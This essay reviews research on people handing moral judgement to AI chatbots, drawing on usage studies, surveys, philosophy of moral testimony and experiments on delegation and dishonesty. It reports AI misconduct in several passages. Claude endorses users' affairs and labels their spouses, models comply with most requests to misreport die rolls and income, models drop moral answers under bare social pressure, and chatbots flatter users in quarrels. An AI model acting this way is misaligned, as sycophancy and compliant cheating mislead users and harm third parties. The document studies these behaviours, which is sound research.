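Severe authority projection was rarer than severe handing over of moral judgement. Even if every conversation with moderate or severe authority projection had also been a severe case of handing over moral judgement, those conversations would make up at most four-fifths of the severe moral cases. So some people rely heavily on Claude's moral verdicts while showing little sign that they see it as above them. This fits the experiments in which machines that didn't seem super-human still changed people's judgements.

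### "Am I doing the right thing?"

In one group of conversations, users asked Claude to judge how they lived, including their spending, drinking or drug use, dating, careers and gaming. They asked questions like "is this okay" and "am I doing the right thing", and Claude told them what they "should" and "must" do. The users replied "you're right" and "I'll do it", and often adopted Claude's moral language and the commitments it prescribed as their own standards. The models rated this group as moderate. The conversations ran from about ten exchanges to more than two hundred.

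More often, users wanted a verdict on somebody else. The most common judgements were about character, such as calling a partner "toxic" or a parent "narcissistic". In a group about family conflicts, one user told Claude, "you're better at the moral math". In another group, people asked whether their affairs were justified, and Claude described their spouses as "emotionally dead" and the affairs as "choosing authenticity".

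In conversations rated moderate or severe for value judgements, nearly all users asked for verdicts and few disputed them. This doesn't necessarily show deference, because a person who asks "am I wrong?" and hears that she isn't may simply have got the support she wanted. The conversations about lifestyle are better evidence of deference, because users also accepted it when Claude treated some of their habits as unhealthy.

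Even there, the models had access only to what people typed. Their summaries describe users as accepting verdicts "without independent moral reasoning", but someone who types "you're right" may have thought about the question beforehand, or may soon forget the verdict. As in the experiments, people persuaded by the machine's reasons would look much the same as people who deferred to it.

Users seem to like these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Such conversations also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025. But a different mix of users may have been rating conversations by the end of that period, so the increase doesn't establish that users in general are handing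 over more.

### What the classifiers could miss

The models rated each conversation separately, so someone who asks Claude one moral question every morning in a new chat, and always follows the answer, would look like an occasional user. This is probably the most important gap, because a steady habit of deferring matters more than one long conversation.

In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, the first model also wrongly discarded about 12% of those in which the full analysis found a moderate or severe potential for distortion.

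To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 English conversations on all seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the person's rating exactly 74% of the time and was within one step 96% of the time. That is reasonable for telling common patterns from rare ones, but not for precisely estimating a rate of 1 in 2,100. If the model wrongly rated just 1 conversation in 5,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up 42% (2,100 ÷ 5,000) of the cases rated severe. A check on 50 conversations couldn't detect errors that rare. Sharma and colleagues say their results shouldn't be read as precise estimates.

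The researchers also looked for conversations in which users' value judgements had actually become distorted, and found none in the main sample. This is only slightly reassuring, because the classifier depended on users expressing regret before the conversation ended, and people who have adopted someone else's values may not notice. The researchers had also found no confirmed example to test it on.

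Anthropic studied its own product with its own models, and it has a commercial interest in low rates. But it published some unflattering findings, and the researchers released the instructions they gave the models so that other companies could run the same analysis. Outsiders can't check the original results without access to the conversations.

### Small rates and large numbers

Sharma and colleagues assume, for illustration, that a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day. At Claude's rates, that would mean:

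- 100,000,000 ÷ 2,100 ≈ 48,000 severe cases of handing over moral judgement a day
- 100,000,000 ÷ 210 ≈ 476,000 moderate cases a day

The assumption of 100 million conversations a day is conservative. It amounts to 700 million a week, which is less than one for each of the 900 million weekly ChatGPT users OpenAI reported in early 2026. If each user had one conversation a week, a rate of one severe case per 2,100 conversations would give 900,000,000 ÷ 2,100 ≈ 430,000 severe cases a week.

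That is a number of conversations, and the number of people depends on how often each person has one. If every severe case came from a different person, 430,000 people would be involved each week. If the same people had such a conversation every day, there would be about 61,000, or roughly 1 user in 15,000. The data can't show whether these cases are a common lapse or a serious dependence among a small group.

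The rates for Claude may also not apply to ChatGPT. About 40% of the Claude conversations involved software development, where people rarely ask about right and wrong. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distorting beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software. A chatbot that people use more for personal matters could have a much higher overall rate.

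### Are religious people more likely to ask?

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) found that religious people were especially likely to ask a machine for moral advice, despite the Vatican's warnings about AI as an oracle. The paper reports two pre-registered surveys of Americans recruited through Prolific, with 348 people in March 2025 and 347 that September. Participants answered the question "How often do you seek moral advice from an AI chatbot?" on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). They used the same scale to say how often they prayed and attended religious services, and the average of those two answers was their score for religious practice.

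People who practised their religion more also asked chatbots for moral advice more often. The correlations were moderate, at 0.31 and 0.33, so religious practice accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often people ask. After the researchers allowed for age, education, income, social status and politics, each extra point of religious practice went with 0.30 more points of advice-seeking in both surveys. Someone at the top of the religious practice scale would therefore score about 1.8 points higher for advice-seeking (6 × 0.30) than someone at the bottom.

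Zheng and colleagues used mediation analysis to explain the link between religious practice and advice-seeking. This method divides a link between two measures into paths that run through other measures. One path ran through seeing chatbots as "trusted authorities" on moral questions. In the second survey, each extra point of religious practice went with 0.158 more points of perceived authority. Each extra point of perceived authority went with 0.512 more points of advice-seeking, with the other measures held constant. Multiplying these two numbers gives the size of the path, 0.081, which is about 23% of the whole link of 0.357. In the first survey, the share was about 21%.

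A general habit of asking for moral advice accounted for more of the link, about 72% in the first survey and 45% in the second. The researchers measured this habit by asking how often people sought moral advice from 13 other sources, none of them religious. Seeing the chatbot as human-like, measured only in the second survey, seemed to account for 26% of the link when they analysed it alone. When they included the other measures, its path shrank to 0.010, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. People who saw chatbots as human-like also tended to see them as authorities, and perceived authority was the better predictor of asking.

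The participants answered all the questions in one sitting, so the data don't show whether religion first makes people see chatbots as authorities, which then leads them to ask for advice. People may instead try a chatbot out of curiosity, like its answers, and only then come to see it as an authority. The statistical model can't rule this out, because it would fit the data perfectly whichever direction its paths ran.

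The whole pattern could also arise because some people tend to choose high numbers on rating scales. Participants reported their religious practice, general advice-seeking and use of chatbots for advice on the same scale, so this tendency would make all three look related. In the second survey, religious practice no longer reliably predicted perceived authority once the researchers adjusted for age, politics and the other background measures. The mediation analysis used the unadjusted figure, which weakens the evidence for the path through authority.

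Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish causes, yet they conclude that religious people may be receptive to AI "not despite their religiosity, but because of it". Showing that religiosity is the cause would need an experiment. Researchers can't assign people a religion, but they could at least test whether perceived authority makes people consult a chatbot. They could tell a random half of a group that ethicists respect the chatbot's advice, then record how often each half consults it over the next month.

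The surveys give little reason to think that religious people are replacing their other advisers with chatbots. People who practised their religion more also sought more advice from people and other sources. In the second survey, the link between religious practice and asking a chatbot was stronger among people with better access to other advice, though this didn't hold when the researchers used people's own descriptions of how religious they were. Someone who also asks her sister and an old friend can compare their answers with the chatbot's, which makes it easier to weigh its verdict instead of simply adopting it.

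## When, if ever, is it right to defer to a machine on a moral question?

How often people adopt a machine's moral verdicts doesn't tell us whether they should. Years before ChatGPT existed, philosophers were already debating whether people should rely on moral testimony, which is someone else's statement that something is right or wrong, offered as a reason to believe it. *A plea for moral deference* lists words philosophers have used to describe relying on such testimony, including "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy".

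### Google Morals

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, compares Google Maps with an imagined app called Google Morals. The imagined app answers any moral question the user types in, such as whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs the animal's suffering. Nobody thinks less of a visitor to New York who uses Google Maps to find her way around. But Howell thinks something would be wrong with simply believing what Google Morals told us, even if we knew it to be reliable.

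He deliberately makes this hard to explain by assuming that moral questions have objectively true answers and that some people know them. Fear of manipulation can't be the whole explanation either. Suppose a man with amnesia learns that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie. He should believe it again. But if he learns that he used to believe abortion was wrong, it seems odd for him to readopt that belief just because he once held it, even though his former self had no motive to deceive him.

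Howell also distinguishes kinds of moral deference, all of which could occur on the ward. If the manager takes the survival percentages on trust, she defers about facts, which is usually harmless. If she has already decided to save the most lives and asks which patient that favours, she defers about what her own values imply. If she asks which triage rule is correct and adopts the answer, she takes the value itself from the machine, which troubles Howell most. If the screen shows only a patient's name, she can't tell whether the choice reflects her values or the machine's.

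### What is missing when people defer

One explanation is that deferring can give people moral knowledge but not moral understanding. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Hills treats understanding why something is right as being able to follow an explanation, give one in your own words, and work out the answer to a similar case from the reasons that apply to it. Suppose the screen shows the eighty-year-old's name, and this is the right answer. The manager still can't tell the younger patient's family why, and she will have to look at the screen again tomorrow, when the patients are sixty and seventy.

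*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* describes a related objection from Hills and Sarah McGrath, that a person who defers can't act in a morally worthy way because she does the right thing on someone else's say-so. Howell thinks this confuses how someone learned a reason with the reason she acts on. Two children might both learn from a priest that lying is wrong. If one then tells the truth because the priest said so, and the other because lying is wrong, only the first seems to act for the wrong reason.

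Howell also doubts that understanding is the only thing missing when someone defers. He compares two characters, Urkel and Ursula. Urkel has mastered ethical theory but has no moral intuitions. He asks Google Morals whether it is bad to cause pain unnecessarily, and whether one should hang an innocent man to prevent a riot. He can then derive and defend his other moral views from the answers. Ursula can't explain her reasons well and depends on others to do it for her, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. She seems the better person even though Urkel understands more.

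His own explanation is that beliefs acquired by deferring tend to stay cut off from a person's character. Someone can learn from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera and still have no wish to hear it. In the same way, the manager might learn from the machine that the sickest patients have a special claim, yet feel nothing when she turns one away.

This is a criticism of the person, and Howell does not think it makes the act wrong. He allows that she should almost always defer if she can't learn a moral fact any other way without a substantial burden, because otherwise she is likely to do something impermissible. On both his account and Hills's, the patients have little to complain about. If the machine is right, the right patient gets the bed, even though the manager lacks something. Her patients could still suffer later if years of deferring left her unable to notice the machine's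 mistakes.

### The case for deferring

Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that, other things being equal, people have a duty to minimise the risk of acting wrongly. If a moral expert is more likely to be right, this duty can make deferring admirable, and sometimes obligatory. A manager who ignores a better judge because she wants to reach her own conclusion exposes her patients to extra risk.

Enoch agrees that deferring seems fishy and thinks emotions explain why. Good people usually care about particular things, such as a patient's fear or a family's grief. A person who defers may care only about doing whatever is right, without seeing what makes it right. He points out that people feel similarly uneasy about any evidence that settles a moral question without showing why. They would be just as uncomfortable relying on a coin that somehow landed heads only for permissible acts, even though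 they wouldn't be deferring to a person.

Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* describes a version of this argument for AI but rejects its conclusion. The argument is based on what forecasters call the outside view. Engineers rely on historical failure rates because their hunches are less accurate, so if an AI system reliably made better moral judgements than people, refusing to follow it would look negligent. The essay instead follows Adam Smith, who held that people must imagine for themselves how an impartial spectator would see their conduct. Smith's view gives the manager a reason to practise judging, but it is a poor justification to offer a patient who lost the bed because the manager judged badly.

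*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that there is nothing especially wrong with relying on others for answers to moral questions, and that people do it all the time. For example, a couple planning their wedding wonder if it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more, and they ask a friend because they would gain if the answer were yes. A girl who can't tell whether her friends are teasing or bullying a new classmate also asks someone else. These people seem sensible, and they may accept the answer without reasoning it through again.

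Hills would say that they are taking advice, which a person examines for herself before accepting it. Sliwa replies that more thinking can make a judgement worse. If self-interest is distorting the couple's judgement, they may spend another hour of reflection only finding better excuses. Some people are also better than others at noticing unfairness, just as doctors who have seen many X-rays are better at telling disease from a harmless blotch. Both points could apply on the ward. If one of the patients is the manager's old teacher, she has reason to distrust her own judgement, and the machine has no personal tie to the patient.

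Sliwa thinks that when someone's moral deference disturbs us, we are reacting to their ignorance rather than to the deference. For example, a man on a lakeshore phones a friend to ask whether he should save a drowning child even though it would ruin his expensive suit. It is shocking that he doesn't know, but given that he doesn't, he is right to phone a reliable friend.

In another example, Eleanor becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong because a friend says so. Sliwa thinks this is a mistake, but only because the question is controversial. Similarly, if experts disagree about whether a painting is a real Monet, its owner can't settle the question by asking one of them, because another expert would have told him the opposite.

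The same problem limits how far Sliwa's argument can help the manager. The choice between triage rules is controversial, so she can't settle it by asking one adviser unless she has reason to think that adviser judges better than the people who disagree. A super-human machine might seem to be such an adviser. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains our suspicion of moral deference by comparing it to deferring to someone no better placed to know than we are. If this is the full explanation, we shouldn't be suspicious of deferring to a machine that is clearly a better moral judge. Google Morals is some evidence against this explanation, because the app still makes people uneasy when they are told to assume it is reliable. But perhaps they can't quite believe that assumption, which in real life would need evidence.

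### How sure would the manager have to be?

Enoch's duty favours deferring only if the machine is more likely to be right, and a machine that forecasts very well may or may not be good at weighing patients' claims. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether it is.

Suppose the manager picks the right patient 70% of the time. The machine picks the right one 95% of the time if its competence carries over from forecasting to morals, and 40% of the time if it doesn't. If the chance of carry-over is *p*, the machine is right with probability

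0.95*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*) = 0.40 + 0.55*p*

This is greater than 0.70 only when *p* is greater than 0.30 ÷ 0.55, or about 55%. If the manager thinks carry-over is as likely as not, the machine's chance of being right is 67.5%. She should then rely on herself, even though the machine may be much better than she is.

But 70% is her average, and she will do better in some cases than in others. The table shows how sure of carry-over she would need to be in each kind of case if the machine's accuracy stayed the same.

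| The manager's position | Chance that she is right | Chance of carry-over needed |
|---|---|---|
| She is torn between the patients | 50% | 18% |
| An average case | 70% | 55% |
| She is confident, with good reason | 90% | 91% |

It could therefore be right for her to defer when she is torn and wrong an hour later in a clearer case. But the machine's accuracy would probably change too, because a case that is hard for her may also be hard for the machine.

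The calculation also counts all mistakes as equally bad. If the competence doesn't carry over, the machine might make mistakes that no decent person would, such as giving no weight to disabled patients. If its mistakes in that case were twice as bad as hers, the chance of carry-over would have to exceed 78%. The calculation also leaves out Hills and Howell's concerns, so a manager who values understanding her own decisions has a reason to set the threshold higher still.

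### Evidence when nobody has the answers

McGrath, in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), raises a puzzle for people who believe in moral facts. If such facts exist, some people should be better than others at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem as normal as deferring to scientists, but it doesn't. Part of the difficulty is identifying the experts, since we can't tell from outcomes whether a moral verdict was right. With a machine, it seems that the only people who could check its choices are those who don't need it.

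If the orthogonality thesis is right, a machine's good forecasts don't show that its moral judgement is good. Bostrom's advice to defer "whenever feasible" assumes that somebody has already established that it is.

Howell thinks the problem is less serious than it looks, because a person who judges well in one area can test an adviser there and then trust the adviser elsewhere. The hospital could try the machine on a few hundred cases on which its whole ethics committee agrees. This would expose a very bad judge but reveal little about how the machine handles cases in which the triage rules conflict. A machine that had merely learned the committee's habits would also pass.

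Howell adds that people trust many scientists because of their reputations, without checking any results themselves. But those reputations ultimately depend on other scientists who can check the results. A panel of ethicists who vouched for the machine would have the same difficulty as the manager.

Disagreement can provide some evidence of a machine's competence even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose the manager always chooses between two patients, she is right 70% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If the machine's competence carries over, it is right 95% of the time, and they disagree in 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 32% of cases. If it doesn't, the machine is right 40% of the time, and they disagree in 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 54%. Over fifty cases, she should expect about 16 disagreements with a good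 machine and 27 with a bad one. To count them properly, she would have to write down her own choice before looking at the screen. The weakest assumption is that the mistakes are unrelated, because a machine that learned from people like her will often agree with her when both are wrong.

Researchers can also check whether a machine contradicts itself. If it blames a woman for a quarrel in one account and clears her in another account of the same facts, at least one verdict is wrong. Consistency doesn't show that a machine is right, since a bigot can be consistent, but counting its contradictions gives researchers a minimum for how often it is wrong.

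### How reliable are the models?

In the Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Muhammad Ahmad and Kazuhiro Takemoto gave similar dilemmas to 52 language models in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025). Among the open-source models, larger ones tended to make choices closer to people's. But newer versions of a model were not consistently closer than older ones, and many models overemphasized particular principles.

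Larger models' choices could become more like ours through better imitation, without any improvement in moral insight. Language models learn from human writing, and developers then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. A larger model can imitate that material more closely. Matching people's choices also doesn't make a model right. In the original experiment, people tended to spare executives over homeless people, and a machine that had learned this preference perfectly would give bad advice about which hospital patients to treat first. A more informative test would use models that had learned only from the writings of a slave-owning society. If the larger ones were more likely to condemn slavery, that would suggest that capability contributes something besides imitation.

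*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested whether models contradict themselves. Four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged who was at fault in 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models then judged rewritten versions of the posts that were meant to preserve the conflict.

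Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is hardly more than chance variation, since the models gave a different verdict 4–13% of the time when they judged the same text again. Changing the point of view, for example by telling the story in the third person, changed 24.3%. If the rewriting left every relevant fact intact, at least one verdict in each changed pair was wrong, so at least 12% of the verdicts across the two versions were wrong. Verdicts were least stable for stories in which the model had originally blamed nobody.

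Some of the rewritten stories also added a sentence that might sway the model. When the narrator said most people she had talked to thought she had overreacted, the models blamed her more. When she said she didn't think she had done anything wrong, it often backfired. On the ward, a verdict might similarly depend on whether a nurse or the patient's daughter had written up the case.

The verdict also depended on how the researchers asked for it. They either asked for the verdict first, asked for the explanation first, or gave the story with no instructions. The verdict was the same under all three in only 35.7% of cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that this had a larger effect than anything else they varied, but the comparison isn't quite fair. They chose the cases for this test so that each type of verdict appeared equally often, which probably meant a larger share of hard cases than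 in the full set. Another model had to turn the free-form answers into verdicts, and when two people tried this on a sample, they agreed only 66% of the time.

An adviser should also change its answer when a challenge is right and keep it when the challenge is wrong. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) gave nine models factual and moral questions with two possible answers. They then told the models, without giving reasons, that experts or most people favoured one of the answers. The table shows how often the models changed their answers under the strongest version of this pressure.

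| | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a wrong answer when the claim was right | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| Gave up a right answer when the claim was wrong | 31.8% | 37.1% |

On moral questions, the models yielded to right and wrong claims about equally often. Models that did better on the factual questions were also better at resisting wrong claims about facts, but not about morals. This looks like direct evidence that competence on factual questions doesn't carry over to moral ones.

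However, the moral results have a serious weakness. Kim and Flanigan counted a moral answer as right if it matched the label in an existing question set called ETHICS. Before any pressure, the models matched these labels 50.3% of the time, about what guessing would produce. If their answers were unrelated to the labels, we would expect them to abandon "right" and "wrong" answers equally often, even though they might behave differently on moral questions they can answer. The low score is suspicious because ETHICS includes questions about everyday conduct, and even GPT-4o scored only 48.6%. Perhaps something went wrong when the researchers converted the questions to a two-answer format.

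Even so, some models easily changed their answers without being given a reason. Under misleading pressure, GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68.2% of its "right" moral answers, while GPT-4o abandoned 13.1%. Asking GPT-4o to reason before answering raised its rate to 34.1%. Telling the models to judge independently of what others think reduced harmful changes, but it reduced helpful ones about as much.

Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, and newer ones may be steadier.

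This evidence makes it hard to defend a value of *p* above 55% for a machine that chooses between triage rules, because its agreement with people may be imitation and its verdicts may depend on how someone describes the case. The 18% the manager needs when she is torn would be easier to defend, though the evidence doesn't establish an exact value. Even when torn, she could reword the case and check whether the verdict changes before she relies on it.

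### When everyone asks the same machine

So far the calculation has covered one manager and one machine. If thousands of hospitals use the same machine, its mistakes will affect all of them at once.

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that when independent judges are each right more than half the time, their majority verdict becomes more reliable as their number grows. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority verdict of three judges is right 78% of the time, and that of eleven is right 92% of the time. With 1,001 judges, it would be wrong less than once in a trillion trillion trillion questions. A machine that is right 90% of the time is more reliable than any one of these judges, but everyone who defers to it will be wrong on the same one question in ten.

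Patients may still be better off with the machine, because hospitals don't settle cases by majority vote. If 1,001 managers each answered the same question alone, about 300 would get it wrong. If they all followed the machine, they would all be wrong one time in ten and all be right the rest of the time, for an average of about 100 wrong answers. The managers do better than the machine only if they compare their answers and learn from the majority, as doctors do when they write guidelines. If everyone follows the machine, a mistake is harder to notice because nobody has answered differently.

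Human judges aren't independent either, because they grow up in the same societies, attend the same medical schools and read the same guidelines. Suppose that on one question in five, a shared prejudice leaves each judge only 30% likely to be right, and that on the others each is 80% likely to be right. Each judge is right 70% of the time overall (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.70). But a majority vote of 1,001 such judges gets nearly all of the questions affected by the prejudice wrong, so it is wrong about 20% of the time, twice as often as the machine. This is a realistic worry, since large majorities have defended slavery.

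This is a good reply to anyone who relies on Condorcet's arithmetic, but even a prejudiced population contains dissenters. In the example, about 300 of the 1,001 judges get each prejudiced question right, and they can try to persuade the rest. If all 1,001 follow a machine that is wrong, there are no dissenters to persuade them otherwise.

Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, think moral machines could slow moral progress. They argue that progress has come from minorities who persuaded a majority. People prefer machines that agree with them, so companies have a reason to build in the values most of their customers already hold. People who consult these machines may then listen less to the minority. Kenward and Sinclair compare this to English employment law, where rules made for masters and servants outlasted that relationship.

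Kenward and Sinclair's evidence is mostly such comparisons and psychological research on people, so it doesn't establish that machines have slowed moral change. A machine might also help a minority by making its best arguments available to everyone. Kenward and Sinclair consider giving machines more progressive values, but they object that a small group of engineers would have to choose those values, and they expect people to resent being lectured by a machine.

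If the machine was trained on the moral judgements of the people it advises, it may share their prejudices. The 10% of questions it gets wrong would then include many that the majority already gets wrong, and following it would do little to correct those errors. Consulting several companies' machines would help only where their mistakes differ, which they are unlikely to do if the companies train them on much the same text. Managers who write down their own answers before seeing the machine's would at least leave a record of who disagreed.

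## Do people behave better or worse when a machine advises or acts for them?

People can change their opinion about a trolley problem without giving anything up, so experiments on stated judgements do not show whether machines change what people do. Researchers can test behaviour by paying participants more if they lie or act selfishly, then counting how many do. The sums are usually small, but participants have to give up money to behave well.

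### Telling a machine to report a die roll

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of what happens when a machine acts for people. Participants in the United States saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each 1 they reported, two cents for each 2, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who claimed ten sixes earned 60.

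In the first study, 152 of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple computer program, which they instructed in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each face of the die, such as "if the roll is 3, report 6". Others chose one of three sets of examples for the program to learn from. In one set the reports matched the rolls, in another some were too high, and in the last they were all sixes. The rest set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

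| How participants reported | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| Through explicit rules | Every rule matched the roll | About 75% |
| Through examples | They chose the accurate examples | About 50% |
| Through a broad goal | They set the dial to "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people did the same task, but those offered the program could choose to report for themselves instead. About half used the program, regardless of how they had to instruct it, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study. Nobody in the first study could choose whether to use the program, so the pattern can't be due to dishonest people choosing to use it.

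The 15% figure probably overstates how many people meant to cheat. Only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest, so someone who set the dial at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. A participant who stopped one notch short of full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. However, Köbis and colleagues also compared the numbers reported in each condition, and their main findings held. People cheated more with the dial than with explicit rules, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

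### Profiting without asking for a lie

Köbis and colleagues explain the results by people's discomfort with lying. People dislike seeing themselves, or being seen, as dishonest, so they lie only when the gain outweighs that discomfort. To earn all 60 cents by reporting for herself, a participant had to enter eight false numbers. With rules, she had to write five false ones. With the dial, she only had to choose "maximize profit", an ordinary goal, and the program produced the false numbers. She could then take the extra 25 cents and tell herself that she had never asked anyone to cheat.

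Bonnefon and colleagues describe similar behaviour outside the laboratory, where people often tell a delegate what outcome they want and deliberately ignore how the delegate achieves it. Köbis and colleagues mention a rental-pricing algorithm whose marketing promised "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" and that unlawfully fixed prices. A landlord could have profited from it without proposing to fix prices. Likewise, the ward manager might tell her system to improve the ward's survival rate, and the system could do this by turning away the patients most likely to die, which she would never explicitly order.

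This explanation is plausible, but some of the results don't fit it well. Writing "if the roll is 1, report 6" is as blatant as lying in person, yet honesty fell from 95% when people reported rolls themselves to 75% when they gave a machine explicit rules. Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected this. Delegating seems to make cheating easier even when the instruction is explicit.

In a later study, participants wrote instructions in their own words and could be as vague as they liked. They said that only about a quarter of their instructions asked for any cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Independent raters judged that 40% did, still far below the rate with the dial. Perhaps being able to be vague matters less than having "maximize profit" on the screen as a ready-made option. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern,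 so they have no direct evidence that a vague order felt less dishonest.

The dial also required only one choice, while lying in person required eight. A fairer test would give everyone a single button, labelled "report six every time" for half of them and "maximize profit" for the rest. If more people pressed the "maximize profit" button, its vague label would be the likely reason.

Participants didn't need to see the machine as super-human for this to happen. The program only adjusted numbers, and the researchers explained to participants how it worked. Participants delegated to it but never asked it what was right, so they weren't deferring to its moral judgement. The intermediary can also be a person. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, an experimental paper from 2022, describes earlier work by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in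 which people appointed another person to decide how much money to give away. They tended to choose agents who would give the least, and donations fell.

### Whether the agent obeys

Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions telling a human agent and an AI agent how to report die rolls. Participants didn't reliably ask the machine to cheat more than the person. To see whether agents would carry out dishonest instructions, the researchers then gave the instructions to 975 people and to OpenAI's GPT-4, and later to three other language models. The human agents earned more if they followed their instructions, but many of those asked to cheat fully still reported honestly.

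The researchers repeated the experiment with a task closer to everyday life. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, knowing that 35% of the amount declared would go to the Red Cross. On average, they told machine agents to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically reliable difference.

People carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating across the two tasks, while the language models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. The models carried out these requests just as often when the instructions had been written for a person, so the wording can't explain the difference.

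Using machines can increase cheating even if people are no more willing to ask a machine to cheat than a person. In the die-roll task, 55 of the 390 participants asked the machine for full cheating. GPT-4o complied 98% of the time, so those 55 requests would have produced about 54 dishonest sets of reports. Human agents complying 40% of the time would have produced 22.

Köbis and colleagues tried to make the models refuse to cheat. A general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness had little effect on the three newer models. The most effective method was to add a sentence to the end of the user's instructions telling the model that it was not permitted to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. This is hard in practice, because someone has to foresee each kind of cheating and write a prohibition for it. Developers have since replaced all four models, and their successors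 may refuse more often.

After trying all the options, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including a majority of those who had cheated. But people who want to cheat may still seek machines out. In another of Köbis and colleagues' experiments, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. In a study by Cohn and colleagues, cited in the 2022 paper, people cheated about three times as much when they interacted with a machine as with a person, and dishonest people preferred the machine.

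### Advice to lie and advice to be honest

A machine can also influence how people act by advising them. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) tested this with larger rewards. Its 1,817 participants each rolled a die in private and reported one number. They could earn 50 pence per point, up to £3, though the researchers paid this bonus to only one in ten. The researchers couldn't tell whether an individual had lied, but honest reports would average 3.5, so they could measure how much a whole group was lying.

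Before reporting, most participants read a short text that encouraged either honesty or a high report. Other people had written half of the texts. The rest came from GPT-J, a small open-source language model that the researchers had trained further on the human advice. The table shows the results for participants who didn't know whether a person or a machine had written their text.

| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six |
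|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| Honest, from AI | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| Honest, from a person | 3.92 | 19.3% |
| Dishonest, from AI | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| Dishonest, from a person | 4.58 | 38.9% |

A fair die gives a six 16.7% of the time, but 32.4% of participants who read dishonest AI advice reported one. If everyone who rolled a six reported it, about 19% of those who didn't roll a six falsely claimed one ((32.4 − 16.7) ÷ 83.3). Without advice, about 5% did.

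Honest advice produced no detectable improvement, whoever wrote it, though it may still have helped. Without advice, the average report was 0.48 points too high, and the statistical uncertainty is large enough that honest AI advice could have removed more than half of that excess. Dishonest AI advice clearly raised reports by 0.61 points, so the harm is much better established than any benefit.

Leib and colleagues suggest that advice to lie works by making the lie easier to justify. Someone tempted to claim a six already knows she should be honest, so advice to be honest adds little, but being told that everyone rounds up gives her an excuse. Participants who had read dishonest advice rated over-reporting as more justifiable (41 out of 100, compared with 28 after honest advice) and more common. However, they gave these ratings after reporting their rolls, so some may have been defending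 what they had just done.

Telling participants whether an AI or another participant had written the advice did not change its effect. Those who learned that it came from an AI read that the system predicted the next word, much like predictive text on a smartphone. Few people would treat predictive text as a moral authority, but the AI's advice to lie was about as effective as another participant's, because it only had to give an excuse to participants who wanted one.

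### A machine that takes the user's side

Chatbots rarely urge people to lie about dice rolls, but they often tell users that their behaviour was good. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common sycophancy is in 11 models and how it affects people in a quarrel. They paid participants a flat fee, so nobody gained or lost money by apologising.

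When people asked for everyday advice, the models endorsed their actions or plans 48% more often than human advisers did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" in which the community had blamed the poster. This second figure is weaker evidence of flattery because the models had to answer only "at fault" or "not at fault", in Reddit's abbreviations, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint of the same title. A model that guessed at random would have sided with the poster about half the time.

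To test how such answers affect people, the researchers asked 1,605 participants to imagine themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum. Reddit users had judged the person in each story to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. Another 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

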